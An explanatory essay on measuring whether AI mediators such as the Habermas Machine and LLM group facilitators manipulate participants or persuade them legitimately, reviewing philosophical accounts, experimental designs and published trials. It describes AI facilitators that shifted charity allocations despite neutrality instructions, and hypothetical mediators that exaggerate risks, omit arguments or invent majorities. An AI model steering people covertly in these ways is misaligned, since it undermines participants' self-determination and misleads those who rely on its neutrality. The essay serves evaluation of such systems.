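# Measuring manipulation and legitimate persuasion by AI mediators

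## What would it mean for an AI mediator to manipulate?

An AI mediator is an AI system that helps people who disagree by summarising their views, drafting common ground or guiding their discussion. In a typical session, each participant privately writes down an opinion, the system turns the opinions into a draft group statement, the participants criticise the draft, and the system revises it. The Habermas Machine, a research system from Google DeepMind, works roughly like this. Other systems, called facilitators, join a live conversation, ask questions and sum up what people have said.

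Participants in mediated sessions often change their minds, and organisers generally hope that some will. *Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation?* (Tessler, Evans and colleagues, 2026) reports that groups were less divided after sessions with the Habermas Machine than before, which means that at least some beliefs changed. That isn't sinister in itself. Someone who learns for the first time why her neighbour objects to a plan has a new reason to weigh, and we should expect such reasons to change some people's minds.

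In an invented example, the residents of two towns share a reservoir and rate a proposed cap on withdrawals from 0 (firmly against) to 100 (firmly in favour). Before mediation, the average rating is 40. An AI mediator collects their views, drafts a joint statement and revises it in response to criticism. Afterwards, the average is 55. The shift, meaning the change from before mediation to after it, is 15 points.

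The 15-point rise in the average, from 40 to 55, could have several causes. The mediator may have told one town how low the water fell last summer, which its residents had never heard. Its summary may have left out what the cap would cost the other town's farmers. Or it may have falsely told every resident that most of their neighbours had already been persuaded. The average would be the same in each case, so it can't show on its own whether the mediator manipulated anyone. An unchanged average wouldn't rule out manipulation either, since a slanted summary could hold people at 40 when an honest one would have moved them. Residents might also have moved just as far by reading one another's opinions without a mediator.

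Steering is any directional effect, intended or not, that the mediator has on what people believe or decide. Manipulation is narrower. It is roughly influence that works by bypassing or corrupting a person's reasoning, whereas legitimate persuasion works by giving people reasons and evidence they can assess for themselves. A developer who says that a mediator influences people only through legitimate persuasion is making a non-manipulation claim. To check such a claim, an evaluator needs a more exact definition of manipulation, which philosophers have been arguing about since at least the 1970s.

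### Competing accounts of manipulation

In everyday usage, "manipulation" covers many kinds of influence. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018, revised March 2026) starts with ten tactics that a man might try on a woman after his reasons have failed to convince her. They include guilt trips, nagging, peer pressure, exaggeration and making her doubt her own judgement. Philosophers usually place such tactics between rational persuasion and coercion, but they disagree about what, if anything, the tactics have in common.

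It is natural to define manipulation as influence that bypasses the target's reason, but this definition is either too narrow or too broad. Taken literally, it would cover subliminal advertising, if that worked the way people imagine, but it excludes nearly everything people complain about. The target of a guilt trip, for example, has plenty to think about. On a looser reading, any non-rational influence counts as manipulation, including graphic warnings about smoking, appeals to the Golden Rule and dressing up for a job interview. That reading would also condemn mediation itself, since mediators routinely ask people to imagine each other's position. One could reply that some appeals to emotion are rational, which is surely right, but the definition would then need to specify which ones.

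Several philosophers hold that manipulation works against reason but do not require it to bypass reason. Cass Sunstein, in *Defining Manipulation* (2025), proposes that manipulation fails to respect a person's "capacity for reflective and deliberative choice". Massimo Renzo goes further and argues that manipulators use the target's reasoning. This view fits mediation well, because a resident who reads a lopsided summary may reason correctly from it and still reach the wrong conclusion.

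In the 1996 version of Robert Noggle's account, to manipulate people is to try to make their states of mind, such as beliefs, desires and emotions, fall short of the norms for those states. A belief should be true, an emotion should suit the situation, and attention should go to what matters most for the choice at hand. Lying is one of many ways to manipulate in this sense. A mediator could also manipulate without saying anything false, for example by dwelling on a single dramatic photograph of a dry reservoir bed in a year of ordinary rainfall.

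This theory has two difficulties. The first is that nagging and emotional blackmail do not seem to induce a faulty mental state, since the target gives in knowingly. In 2025 Noggle widened the theory to cover such cases, arguing that pressure works by getting people to act against their own better judgement, which is also a mistake, and that manipulation in general is influence that works by inducing mistakes. Whether pressure always works that way is still disputed. The second difficulty, which matters more for measurement, is whose standard determines what counts as faulty. Some of these philosophers mean the influencer's own standard, so a tester has to find out what a language model takes to be true or relevant. Others mean an objective standard, so the tester has to know what the residents ought to think about the cap. That depends partly on hydrology and partly on how two towns should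 share a loss, and the second question may have no correct answer to compare the residents' views with.

Daniel Susser, Beate Roessler and Helen Nissenbaum avoid the problem by defining manipulation as hidden influence, which affects people in a way they are not conscious of and could not easily become conscious of. This definition is appealing for software, whose workings users rarely see. Klenk (2021), in *(Online) manipulation*, collects counterexamples. In one, from Anne Barnhill, a father tells his daughter over and over that her parents will be sick with fear if she goes to New York. She can see what he is doing, but she eventually cancels the trip. In another, from Moti Gorin, an employee openly tempts a colleague, a recovering alcoholic, to drink so that the colleague will miss a promotion.

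Defenders of the hidden-influence view reply that if the target sees the pressure and could resist it, she has acted on bad reasons, which is her own doing, and if she could not resist it, someone has coerced her. This reply is not very convincing, since most people would still call the father manipulative. Klenk also has an argument that does not depend on intuitions about cases. If manipulation must be hidden, a car salesman who plays on a buyer's pride stops being a manipulator when the buyer notices. Whether he manipulated the buyer would depend on how alert the buyer was, and the buyer would be partly to blame for not being alert. Applied to AI mediators, the view has the awkward consequence that a sufficiently clear notice on the first screen would turn manipulation into something else, even if the mediator wrote the same messages with the same effect.

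Klenk's own test is how the influencer chooses a method. A manipulator wants someone to do, think or feel a certain thing, and picks a method for bringing that about without regard to whether it reveals to the person any reasons there may be for doing, thinking or feeling it. The manipulator would have chosen the same method even if it revealed none. Because the test concerns the method, a parent may care a great deal that a child has good reasons to go to bed and still manipulate the child by using a trick that reveals none of them, though Klenk thinks this manipulation is quite possibly harmless. The Cardiff University blog post *Rethinking Manipulation* illustrates what it calls the indifference view with a political trickster who discovers that the voters are rational and well informed after all. He switches to sound arguments at once because they are now what works. He still seems manipulative,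 since only the effect ever mattered to him.

A system that its developers have trained to maximise agreement is much like that trickster. It may give only good reasons for as long as good reasons get people to agree. Such a system can be defended partly on the grounds that, when it aims at statements people will endorse, it is looking for words that fit the opinions they already have rather than trying to change them. But the same score would reward changing those opinions if that turned out to be easier.

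It may sound odd to call software careless or to say it wants anything. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists several responses. One is to deny that manipulation requires intention. Another is to insist that it does and conclude that machines never manipulate, but then every claim that an AI mediator doesn't manipulate would be true and uninformative. A third is to say that machines manipulate in a looser sense, and a fourth is to blame designers who did not take enough care. The choice matters less for testing than it seems to, because the residents' reasoning suffers the same damage whether or not anything intended it. A tester can look for that damage, and for the methods that cause it, without first deciding what the system intends.

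Shlomo Cohen doubts that a definition is possible. He treats manipulation as a cluster concept, with clear cases at one end, innocent influence at the other and no boundary between them. Barnhill suggests a more practical approach: leave the definition open, identify the feature of an influence that bothers people and ask whether influence of that sort is a problem. Testers of AI mediators more or less have to work this way, because each account above describes a problem that could occur in a mediated discussion without the others.

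### Harm in the process and harm in the outcome

Suppose the mediator exaggerates the risk of drought, the residents accept the cap as a result, and the cap serves both towns very well. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation*, a Google DeepMind study by Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues (2026), would still count the exaggeration as harmful. It distinguishes process harm, which manipulation always does because it undermines a person's ability to deliberate, from outcome harm, which occurs only if the attempt succeeds and the new belief or action is bad for the person. The exaggerating mediator does only process harm. A bad outcome can also occur without manipulation, for example if the mediator passes on the best available rainfall forecast, the residents weigh it sensibly, and the forecast is wrong.

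Most philosophers would agree that a good result does not make the method legitimate. Otherwise, the long debate over whether governments may "nudge" citizens for their own good would have ended once someone showed that the nudges helped them. But Article 5 of the EU's AI Act, as Akbulut and colleagues point out, prohibits manipulative techniques only where they cause or are likely to cause significant harm. A mediator could therefore comply with the Act and still falsely claim that it does not manipulate.

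The distinction also leads to two measurements. Propensity is how often a system uses manipulative cues, such as appeals to guilt or false urgency. Efficacy is how much people's beliefs or actions change after talking to it. Akbulut and colleagues use propensity as a stand-in for process harm and efficacy for outcome harm. Efficacy is a loose stand-in, as they acknowledge, because it includes changes caused by good arguments. In the reservoir case, all 15 points would count towards efficacy, whichever account of the mediator is true.

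### What a mediator owes the parties

People expect an advocate to win others over to her side, but a mediator has promised something different. For human mediators in the United States, the usual statement of that promise is the *Model Standards of Conduct for Mediators* (2005), which the American Arbitration Association, the American Bar Association and the Association for Conflict Resolution adopted jointly. The standards do not have the force of law unless a court or regulator adopts them.

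Its first principle is party self-determination, which means that the parties make "free and informed choices as to process and outcome". The mediator must not undermine those choices for reasons such as a higher settlement rate. The mediator must also be impartial, meaning free from favouritism, bias or prejudice, and must withdraw if that becomes impossible. The mediator must disclose conflicts of interest and never knowingly misrepresent a material fact. A mediator should also not agree to a fee that depends on the result of the mediation or the size of the settlement. Training an AI mediator by rewarding it for the agreement it produces looks a lot like such a fee.

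Because a mediator has a duty of impartiality, it can do wrong by steering people even when nobody would call it manipulation. Suppose the reservoir mediator has a slight tendency to phrase the case for the cap more clearly than the case against it. Its reasons are all true, and the residents can assess every one of them. This would be legitimate persuasion if a campaigner did it, but it is favouritism when a mediator does. If the tendency shows up in every town that uses the system, the favouritism is on a scale that no individual mediator could manage.

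A mediator also has powers that a campaigner lacks. It decides how much each side hears of the other, in what order and in whose words, and which options make it into the draft. The political scientist William Riker called winning by these means "heresthetic", which he glossed as "structuring the world so you can win". Some influence is unavoidable, because every summary has to put something first and leave something out, but that does not excuse every kind of influence. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy makes this point with a packed subway car, where passengers cannot avoid bumping into each other but are still not entitled to shove a rival for a job out of the door just as it closes.

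James Coben, a law professor who had mediated for a decade, wrote in a 2000 column that human mediators "routinely and unabashedly engage in manipulation and deception to foster settlements". The column is now part of the course materials in EDNY ADR Department and Columbia Law School's *Mediation Manipulation* (2019). His examples range from gentle to outrageous. A mediator restates a demand for $100,000 as a request for "substantial compensation". In private meetings with one side, a mediator overstates progress early on to keep people going, then predicts deadlock when a deal is close to win a last concession. Some encourage the parties to skip lunch. In an example Coben borrows from another writer, the mediator invents a demand so that it can be dropped later.

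Coben's evidence is experience, training manuals and a show of opinion at one professional event, so "routinely" is an insider's impression rather than a measured rate. Other insiders share that impression. Greg Bond, a practising mediator, states in Wolters Kluwer's *Mediator = Manipulator?* that "master mediators are master manipulators", and he means it partly as praise. Coben also complained that the professional codes of the time dealt with manipulation by the parties but hardly mentioned manipulation by the mediator. The 2005 text's ban on knowing misrepresentation closes some of that gap, but it does not cover framing, timing, strategic silence or strategic sympathy.

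Coben and Love (2010), in *Trick or Treat*, later argued that all helpful interventions are manipulative in the sense of skilful handling, and that a mediator who avoided them would be a bad one. They judge whether a move is acceptable by asking whether it supports the parties' self-determination and whether it is consistent with the integrity of the process. By this test, a mediator may relabel a fight over "custody" as a discussion of "parenting arrangements", so long as both sides get the same treatment. But the mediator may not present one side's proposal as their own idea to stop the other side from discounting it. Coben and Love suggest instead asking the party whether the proposal would look different if it had come from somebody else. Their rule of thumb is to distrust any covert move that would make a party feel tricked in hindsight.

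A developer could say, quite possibly truthfully, that its mediator manipulates no more than a human professional does. That would be useful to know, especially for a town whose only alternative is a human mediator, but it wouldn't show that the AI doesn't manipulate. Human mediators describe their own practice as manipulative, and nobody seems to have measured how much they manipulate. There are also reasons to hold an AI mediator to a stricter standard. Coben's main worry was that repeat players, such as lawyers and large companies, know the tricks and expect them, while one-time participants do not. With an AI mediator, the operator is the repeat player and every resident is there for the first time. Tarsney, in *Deception and Manipulation in Generative AI*, argues for stricter standards for AI than for people because he is concerned about the scale on which AI could deceive and manipulate.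 He proposes treating a statement as manipulative if it leads people away from the choices they would endorse under "semi-ideal" conditions, a standard that many human mediators would routinely fail. The better benchmark from the human profession is probably its written code, with the questions from *Trick or Treat* added, rather than the conduct tolerated in practice.

### From accounts to signs

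A tester cannot directly observe what any of the accounts describes, but each account suggests a trace that manipulation would tend to leave in the residents' ratings or the mediator's messages.

| Sign | Account that suggests it | At the reservoir |
|---|---|---|
| Excess over the evidence | Faulty mental states | Residents who read the same facts and arguments without the mediator move much less |
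| Departure from balanced deliberation | Bypassing or misusing reason | Residents who hear both sides fairly end up somewhere else |
| Fading | Bypassing reason; pressure | The average drifts back towards 40 once the sessions are over |
| Rejection on reflection | Faulty mental states; Tarsney's semi-ideal conditions | Residents learn how the change came about, think it over and withdraw their new ratings |
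| Loss under disclosure | Hidden influence | Residents who know the mediator's goals and methods from the start hardly move |
| Telltale techniques | Indifference to reasons; pressure | The transcripts contain guilt, false urgency or imaginary majorities |

These signs are only loosely linked to the accounts of manipulation. A shift in someone's view can fade without any manipulation, because people forget good arguments as well as bad ones. The father's guilt trip would still work after full disclosure, because his daughter already knew what he was doing. Klenk's account is the hardest to tie to a sign, since an indifferent mediator that happens to use sound arguments leaves transcripts with nothing suspicious in them and residents who are well informed. To detect such a mediator, a tester would have to give it a dispute in which the sound arguments do not lead to agreement, and see what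 it tries next.

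## How can the mediator's influence be told apart from the group's own change of mind?

Besides reading the mediator's drafts, residents in a mediated session put their own views into words, perhaps for the first time, and learn what people in the other town think. They also rate the cap twice, and second answers often differ from first ones even when nothing relevant has happened in between. Any of these could account for part of the rise from 40 to 55.

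Some people change their answer when asked the same question twice, even if nothing relevant happens in between. In *Improving Group Deliberation through AI-Guided Self-Reflection*, Li, Qian and colleagues (2026) asked people to rate a policy on a seven-point scale, showed some of them an unrelated seven-minute video, and then asked again. Of those who watched the video, 17.4% gave a different answer. When organisers put a group together because its members disagree, some of the extreme first answers are also flukes, so the members will tend to look closer together the second time, whatever they did in the meantime.

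The tester wants to know what views the same residents would have held without the mediator. Nobody can observe that, so testers usually assign residents at random to sessions with or without the mediator and compare the two groups' average views. Random assignment matters because people who volunteer for AI mediation may already be more willing to change their minds. The hard part is deciding what the sessions without the mediator should consist of.

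### What each comparison group isolates

Suppose the organisers recruit several hundred more residents and assign them at random to the sessions in this table. The figures are invented. Every group starts at 40, and the ordinary AI mediator's group ends at 55.

| Session | Average afterwards | What the gap from 55 reflects |
|---|---|---|
| None: residents only rate the cap twice | 42 | Everything about the session |
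| Residents read one another's opinions, with no mediator | 47 | Mediation, over and above hearing from the neighbours |
| A human mediator follows the same procedure | 53 | Whatever is peculiar to an AI mediator |
| A different model gets the same instructions | 54 | Whatever is peculiar to this model |
| The same model gets instructions to favour the cap, or to oppose it | 61 or 46 | How far the model moves people when it is trying to |

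Residents who had no session also shifted by 2 of the 15 points, so the session caused the other 13. Reading the neighbours' opinions accounts for 5 of those 13. That comparison matters a great deal for a claim of non-manipulation, because learning what the neighbours think is one of the least suspicious reasons to change one's mind. The remaining 8 points come from mediation, but they include the effect of anything useful the mediator did, such as noticing that both towns would accept a drought fund. An evidence-only control, which gives residents the same facts and arguments without the mediator, would help separate the effect of that material from the mediator's other effects.

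The tester can compare the AI with a human mediator to check whether the effect depends on the mediator being an AI. A gap of 2 points between them suggests that it mostly doesn't. This wouldn't rule out manipulation by the AI, since human mediators by their own account manipulate people too. For a fair comparison, the human also needs the same information, time and chance to revise as the AI, which is hard to arrange when the AI writes a draft in seconds.

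Using a second model as mediator helps expose quirks of the first. If the two models push residents in different directions, at least one is steering them. If both push residents towards the cap, the arguments may favour it, or both models may have learned the same bias from similar training text.

Reversed instructions show how far the mediator can steer a group. The tester tells the same model to favour the cap in some groups and oppose it in others, without telling the residents. If the groups reach about the same average either way, the model has little power to steer in this setting, and the ordinary shift probably comes from the residents. In the table the two versions end 15 points apart, so the model can steer these groups. The ordinary mediator's 55 is slightly above the midpoint of 53.5, which is at most weak evidence that it favours the cap. An average near 61, the result when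 the mediator was told to favour the cap, would be more worrying, although an honest discussion might also end there if the case for the cap is strong.

Real experiments rarely include more than two or three of these groups. *Bringing Everyone to the Table* (Alsobay, Rothschild and colleagues, 2025) has one of the better designs. In it, 1,475 people in 281 live groups had ten minutes to choose a host city for a sporting event. Each member saw only some of the facts about the three fictional cities, distributed so that everyone's own set favoured one city while the full set favoured another. Some groups had no facilitator, some saw a single message encouraging them to share what they knew, some had a human facilitator, and some had GPT-4o. The human and the model received the same core instructions and no information about the cities, so neither could persuade anyone with facts of its own.

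The single message is a useful comparison because it tests whether a one-line reminder would work as well as the AI facilitator. It did not fully match the facilitator. Groups with the AI facilitator brought up 2.9 more facts on average than groups with no help, 1.6 more than groups that saw the message, and 2.5 more than groups with a human facilitator. But the extra facts did not lead to better choices. Groups chose the best city 31% of the time with no help, 21% with the message, 30% with a human and 23% with the AI, and these differences are small enough to be due to chance.

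Even here, the human and AI facilitators differed in more than one way. The humans were ordinary recruits who sent about nine messages of nine words each. The AI sent about seven, averaging 79 words. It addressed somebody by name in 68% of its messages, compared with 25% for the humans. Alsobay and colleagues suggest that this direct prompting may have drawn out the extra facts. If so, a human told to do the same might have matched the AI.

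*LLM Facilitation of Group Decision-Making* (2026), a newer experiment, did find an effect on decisions. Groups had to pick the right candidate, and 56.5% of those with AI facilitation did so, against 32.6% of those deciding on their own. There were 46 groups in each of the two AI conditions, and the estimate is imprecise, with the AI multiplying the odds of a correct choice by somewhere between 1.15 and 6.28. Unlike the reservoir question, tasks like these have a correct answer, so a researcher can see whether the facilitator's influence moved people towards it.

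### The Habermas Machine experiments

The original Habermas Machine study, *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation* (Tessler, Bakker and colleagues, 2024), is the best-known attempt to separate a mediator's influence from everything else. Its experiments involved 5,734 people in the United Kingdom and covered questions such as whether to lower the voting age to 16.

The system uses two language models fine-tuned from Chinchilla, an older DeepMind model. One writes a batch of candidate group statements, for instance 32. The other, a reward model, predicts how each participant would rank the candidates, based on the opinion that participant wrote. The system treats these predicted rankings as ballots in a ranked-choice election and puts forward the winners. Its counting rule prevents near-identical statements from splitting the vote.

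After this simulated election, participants, usually in groups of five, ranked several statements themselves, criticised the winner and then ranked the revised versions. Groups worked through three questions in about an hour. Everyone rated how far they agreed with a position on each question before and after the whole session.

The researchers used these ratings to calculate a group agreement index, which is the percentage of the group on one side minus the percentage on the other. It runs from 0 for an even split to 100 for unanimity. After the session, the index was about 8 points higher on average, and in one set of groups the share that was unanimous rose from 22.8% to 38.6%. In a group of five with nobody neutral, one person changing sides can move the index by 40 points, for example from 20 (a 3–2 split) to 60 (4–1). An average gain of 8 points is therefore equivalent to one such change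 in every five discussions.

The index can show that people moved closer to agreement, but not which position they moved towards. A group that goes from four in favour and one against to one in favour and four against scores 60 both times. A mediator could therefore steer many people without changing the index.

To test whether the groups had converged simply because people learned what others thought, Tessler and colleagues recruited another 372 people in 75 groups, who rated each other's opinions rather than the machine's statements. The agreement index in these groups fell by half a point, which is indistinguishable from zero, and the difference from the mediated groups was statistically significant. This is good evidence that the procedure had an effect beyond that of reading other people's opinions.

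The comparison with unmediated groups is weaker evidence about the mediator itself. The researchers recruited those groups separately, so they may have differed from the mediated groups from the start. The mediated groups also had more to do, since they wrote critiques and saw revisions. The unmediated groups never talked and only read and rated one another's paragraphs. When people do talk, they often converge without any mediator. The control groups in Li and colleagues' trial, for example, moved closer together during an ordinary text chat. So the lack of convergence in the unmediated groups doesn't show that people would stay divided if they discussed the issue without a mediator.

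### Did the human mediators have the same effect?

To compare the machine with human mediators, the researchers formed 75 groups of six and randomly picked one member of each to mediate. These mediators had some training and could earn a generous bonus for every statement the group liked best. Participants saw one statement from the human and one from the machine, and preferred the machine's 56% of the time. The machine's statements were longer (about 126 words against 105), but participants still endorsed them more strongly after the researchers adjusted for length. Outside raters found the machine's statements clearer and less likely to express the writer's own opinion, but no fairer as summaries of what people had said.

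The 56% preference figure has become the headline result, but it is very weak evidence about manipulation, because people might prefer a statement because it is fair or because it flatters them. In addition, the human mediators were amateurs who never received critiques or revised their statements.

In an exploratory analysis, Tessler and colleagues found that people's opinions also converged, in a similar way, in rounds where the human mediator's statement beat the AI's. They suggest that the cause may be this style of mediation, in which a go-between consults each person privately, rather than anything special about the AI.

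That explanation is plausible, but the analysis can't establish it. Everyone in those rounds had read the machine's statement as well as the human's, so the machine may have contributed to the convergence even when it lost. The human's wins also weren't random, and perhaps came mostly on questions where the group was already close to agreeing. A cleaner experiment would randomly assign each group either a human or an AI mediator and let both kinds revise their statements. If the result held up, it would count against the idea that an AI mediator has special power over people, but leave open whether both kinds had manipulated them.

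### The argument that AI bias did not cause the shifts

The study's last experiment was a virtual citizens' assembly with 200 people chosen to be representative of the UK population. All the groups discussed the same nine questions, so it was possible to see whether they moved in the same direction. There was some evidence that they did on five of the nine. Support for reducing the number of people in prison rose from 60% to 75%, and support for making it easier for asylum seekers to enter the country rose from 39% to 51%. Support also grew for encouraging national pride, raising the minimum wage and reaching net zero, while opinions on Brexit didn't move.

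The results might look much like this if the machine were politically biased, or if people across the country tended to find the same arguments convincing after thinking the matter over. The assembly had no unmediated groups to help tell these explanations apart. In Li and colleagues' trial, which had a control group, participants moved on average against police use of live facial recognition and against work requirements for Medicaid, the US public health insurance programme, to a similar degree whether or not they had talked to an AI. Without the control group, someone could easily have blamed the AI for both shifts.

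Tessler and colleagues used differences between the statements in place of a control group. They converted every opinion and group statement into a list of 768 numbers representing its meaning, found the direction in this 768-dimensional space that runs from disagreeing with a position to agreeing with it, and placed each statement on that scale. For each group, they then calculated the fraction of its statements that fell on the "agree" side of the group's median opinion. If slanted statements were moving people, groups with a higher fraction should have shifted further towards agreement. The relationship was not statistically significant (P = 0.152), and the researchers concluded that bias in the AI did not explain the shifts.

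This was a sensible test, and few studies have anything comparable, but it doesn't rule out bias. The estimate was 0.11 with a standard error of 0.07, so the data are compatible with no effect and also with one twice as large as the estimate. The scale is also rough, since a person's position on it accounts for only about 41% of the variation in how people rated their own agreement. It measures how far a statement leans, but it would probably miss the bias in a statement that sits in the middle and leaves out one side's best argument. The test also compares groups only with one another, so it couldn't detect a slant if the machine skewed its statements on prisons by the same amount in every group. Detecting that would require groups without the machine, or with a different one.

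In a related analysis, minority views made up 29% of the opinions on average. They received a weight of 0.29 in the machine's first statements and 0.36 in the revised ones, so the statements didn't simply reflect the majority view. People's ratings still moved towards the majority more often than away from it.

### The critics and the 2026 reply

Much of the published criticism of the Habermas Machine is about democracy rather than measurement. Henrik Skaug Sætra, in BLOG@CACM's *Computation and Deliberation*, objects that people who sit alone and interact only with a machine are not deliberating. Palomo Hernández (2025), in *Towards Automating Deliberation?*, argues that the design overrates agreement and reduces people to producing and rating opinions. According to *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* (2026), Volpe objects to the name because Habermas never wanted deliberation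 arranged to end in consensus.

The objection about agreement also applies to testing. The researchers trained the mediator to win people's endorsement and then judged it largely by that endorsement, so high ratings can't show that it persuaded people fairly.

Two other criticisms concern what caused the shifts. Participants knew that an algorithm had written the statements. Sætra suspects that people see a machine as neutral and so examine its statements less critically, and calls for research on whether people judge the same statement differently when it comes from an AI rather than a human. MINT's *Letter in Science (2025): 'AI Mediators May Change Deliberative Outcomes'* summarises a letter in which Joshua Cohen and Henrik Kugelberg argue that people may trust the system because they misunderstand design choices such as how it ranks statements. For example, someone might mistake the predicted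 votes in the simulated election for real ones.

Sætra's point calls for an experiment that would be easy to run. All the groups would read the same statements, but half would be told that a person wrote them and half that an AI did. If people changed their views more when they believed an AI was the author, part of the AI's influence would come from its reputation rather than from the reasons in the text. That wouldn't necessarily be manipulation, since trusting a source can be reasonable, but it would be hard to call it persuasion by reasons people had assessed for themselves.

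In their 2026 paper, Tessler and colleagues concede that private mediation does little to build trust or empathy between participants, and that experiments will have to settle whether an agreement can last without these. They also see an advantage in privacy, because people may say what they really think when nobody is watching. On consensus, they reply that "common ground" can be a statement that the group agrees on one point and disagrees on another, so it need not mean that everybody believes the same thing.

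Their reply on trust is less satisfying. They mainly discuss algorithm aversion, the tendency to distrust a machine even when it does better than a person, which is the opposite of what the critics fear. Their proposal to show participants the reward model's predictions, so that people can correct them, would help with the misunderstandings that worry Cohen and Kugelberg. They also report that participants in the original study almost never felt unwanted pressure to adopt a view, which is reassuring about pressure people notice, such as nagging and guilt trips, but doesn't address influence they don't notice.

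### Steering without any gain in agreement

A live facilitator has more chances to influence a group than a system that only drafts statements. Parisi, Thain and colleagues (2026), in *Real-Time Group Dynamics with LLM Facilitation*, studied this with 879 people in groups of three, who helped divide a real donation of $7,200 among nine charities. In each round, every member privately split a budget between three of the charities, the group discussed the split by text for five minutes, and each member then split the budget again. Groups that agreed more had a greater say in where the money went.

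The first study, with 204 people, compared three models given the same brief instructions. The second, with 675, used only Gemini 2.5 Flash, in two roles. One version summarised the discussion, and the other intervened when it detected specific problems, such as hasty agreement. Each group also did one round with no facilitator, and the order of the rounds was random. Each group could therefore be compared with itself, which removes a lot of noise, but habits picked up from a facilitator could have carried over into a later round without one.

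Neither version of the facilitator raised consensus significantly more than conversation alone. On a scale from 0 to 100, consensus in groups without a facilitator rose from 52 to 81 after five minutes of conversation. It rose from 50 to 82 with the summariser and from 51 to 78 with the other version. There wasn't much room for improvement, as the median unfacilitated group ended in complete agreement.

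Groups allocated their money differently when a facilitator was present. The Global Fund for Women received a share 5.5 percentage points smaller with the problem-spotting facilitator than with no facilitator, and 3.8 points smaller with the summariser. Without comparing allocations, the researchers might have concluded that the facilitators had no influence. Both facilitators had instructions to stay neutral, and the summariser also had instructions not to suggest allocations.

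Parisi and colleagues propose an explanation based on the transcripts, in which the facilitators kept repeating the splits that participants had suggested, including unusual ones. Suppose one member suggests 10/60/30 before anyone else has named figures. Once the facilitator writes "we have a proposal for 10/60/30", the group has figures to start from, and one person's odd idea looks like an official option, even though the facilitator has said nothing false and proposed no split of its own. The allocations shifted most for the charities on which people's splits varied most, which fits this explanation.

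The explanation is probably incomplete, because repeating outliers should sometimes raise a charity's share and sometimes lower it, and these effects should roughly cancel out over many groups. For one charity to lose consistently, either the outliers must have tended to be low, or the facilitators must have repeated the low ones more. An easy test would be to run the same facilitator with an instruction never to repeat a figure and see whether the gap closes.

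The evidence for steering also needs some care, since the researchers planned the study around consensus and describe the steering analysis as exploratory. Nine charities and two facilitators gave 18 comparisons, and a few would look striking by chance. The reported P values for the Global Fund for Women are below 0.001, small enough to survive a correction for multiple comparisons if the test was appropriate. But the researchers used a Welch t-test, which assumes independent observations, and three people who have just agreed on a split are not independent. The result for the International Fund for Animal Welfare is weaker. Its share rose with Gemini in the first study relative to groups without a facilitator, but that study had no such groups, so the baseline must have come from elsewhere.

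Neither study included a human facilitator. A person summarising the discussion might well have repeated the same odd proposals, in which case the problem is with summarising rather than AI. That makes no difference to an organiser choosing between an AI facilitator and none, but a developer would need a comparison with human facilitators to support a claim that its product steers no more than a person would.

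Parisi and colleagues also report that participants trusted the process more under the same conditions in which the facilitators steered the outcome. If they are right, organisers can't rely on participants to notice the steering, but the evidence is limited. The published questionnaire has no question about trust, average satisfaction was 4.5 out of 5 with and without a facilitator, and people felt about equally well heard. People did prefer having a facilitator, often because it seemed to include everyone, even though it didn't make their contributions any more equal. It is safer to conclude that people can like a facilitator and be content with the result while it shifts their money.

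### When the AI changes the timing of a shift

The October 2026 trial by Li and colleagues shows how much results can depend on when the tester measures. The trial had 1,173 participants in 391 groups of three. Before a group discussion, some participants spent seven minutes with a chatbot that asked about their views without arguing for any position. Others answered similar questions in writing, and the rest watched an unrelated video. The discussion had no AI in it, so the chatbot wasn't a mediator in the full sense.

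Participants rated the policy at the start, after the warm-up and after the discussion.

| | AI chatbot | Written reflection | Unrelated video |
|---|---|---|---|
| Changed their rating before the discussion | 30.1% | 23.0% | 17.4% |
| Average size of the change, start to finish (seven-point scale) | 0.73 | 0.76 | 0.79 |

From the three measurements, it appears that the chatbot led people to do some of their rethinking early, and that the other groups caught up once they started talking. Measuring only until the end of the warm-up would have suggested that the chatbot made people much more likely to change their minds, while comparing only the start and the finish would have shown no effect. A mediator could also bring forward changes of mind that would have happened anyway, which is one reason to keep a comparison group until the end of the process, not just until the AI has finished.

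Li and colleagues take the equal totals as a sign that the chatbot did not systematically steer people. The totals alone can't show this, because two groups can move equally far in opposite directions, but the researchers also found no difference in the direction of movement, which makes their case much stronger. Opinions within groups converged somewhat more during the discussion after the chatbot than after the video. The gap between the most extreme members shrank by 0.56 points, compared with 0.37, although the reported P values compare each group with no change, not with the other groups.

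By contrast, *Learning to GUIDE the Group* (Liu, Kuo and colleagues, 2026) reports that people's stances moved 0.15 points on a five-point scale towards the motions under discussion in both of its studies of AI facilitators. Neither study had groups without a facilitator, so it is impossible to tell how much of this shift the AI caused.

### Why a thousand participants may count as 455

All these comparisons involve groups, so the evidence is weaker than it would be from the same number of people who never met. The five members of a group read the same draft from the mediator, and if one resident tells a moving story about a failed harvest, they all hear it and their ratings may rise together.

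Statisticians measure this with the design effect, 1 + (m − 1) × ρ, where m is the number of people in each group and ρ is the within-group correlation, roughly the share of the variation in people's answers that comes from differences between groups. With groups of five and a correlation of 0.3, the design effect is 1 + 4 × 0.3 = 2.2. A study with 1,000 participants is then about as informative as one with 1,000 / 2.2 ≈ 455 unconnected people.

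Ignoring this makes results look more certain than they are, because the true margin of error is larger by a factor of √2.2, or about 1.5. A shift that seems to be 2.5 standard errors from zero, which most researchers would call significant, is really only about 1.7 away, which they would not call significant. In a test for manipulation, this error could lead researchers to conclude that a harmless mediator had steered the group, or lead a developer to claim that a study was large enough to detect any steering when it wasn't.

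The remedy is to assign whole groups at random and treat the group as the unit of analysis. Alsobay and colleagues did this by averaging the survey answers within each group. This matters more when a discussion succeeds, because success raises the correlation between members' answers. Many of the charity groups ended in complete agreement, in which case the correlation is close to 1 and three people provide little more information than one. If the Welch tests in that study treated each person's final split as a separate observation, the P values are too small.

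Smaller groups make a sample of the same size more informative. With the same correlation of 0.3, a thousand people in groups of three give as much information as 625 unconnected people, compared with 455 for groups of five. Adding participants doesn't make up for a shortage of topics or mediators. Doubling the number of people in the citizens' assembly would still have left it with nine questions and one system.

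## Did participants move as far as the evidence warranted?

A comparison group can show how much the mediator shifted participants' views, but not whether it shifted them too much. If a hydrologist's report came up only in the mediated sessions, the residents who read it ought to end up with different views from those who never saw it, but it is harder to say how different.

Probability theory gives an exact answer to this question for claims that are simply true or false. Many of the beliefs behind "The cap is a good idea" are claims of this kind, although that statement itself is not. One is that, at some point in the next ten years, the reservoir will run too low to supply both towns if there is no cap.

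### The ideal test

Bayes' theorem says how far a person should move on receiving new evidence:

posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio

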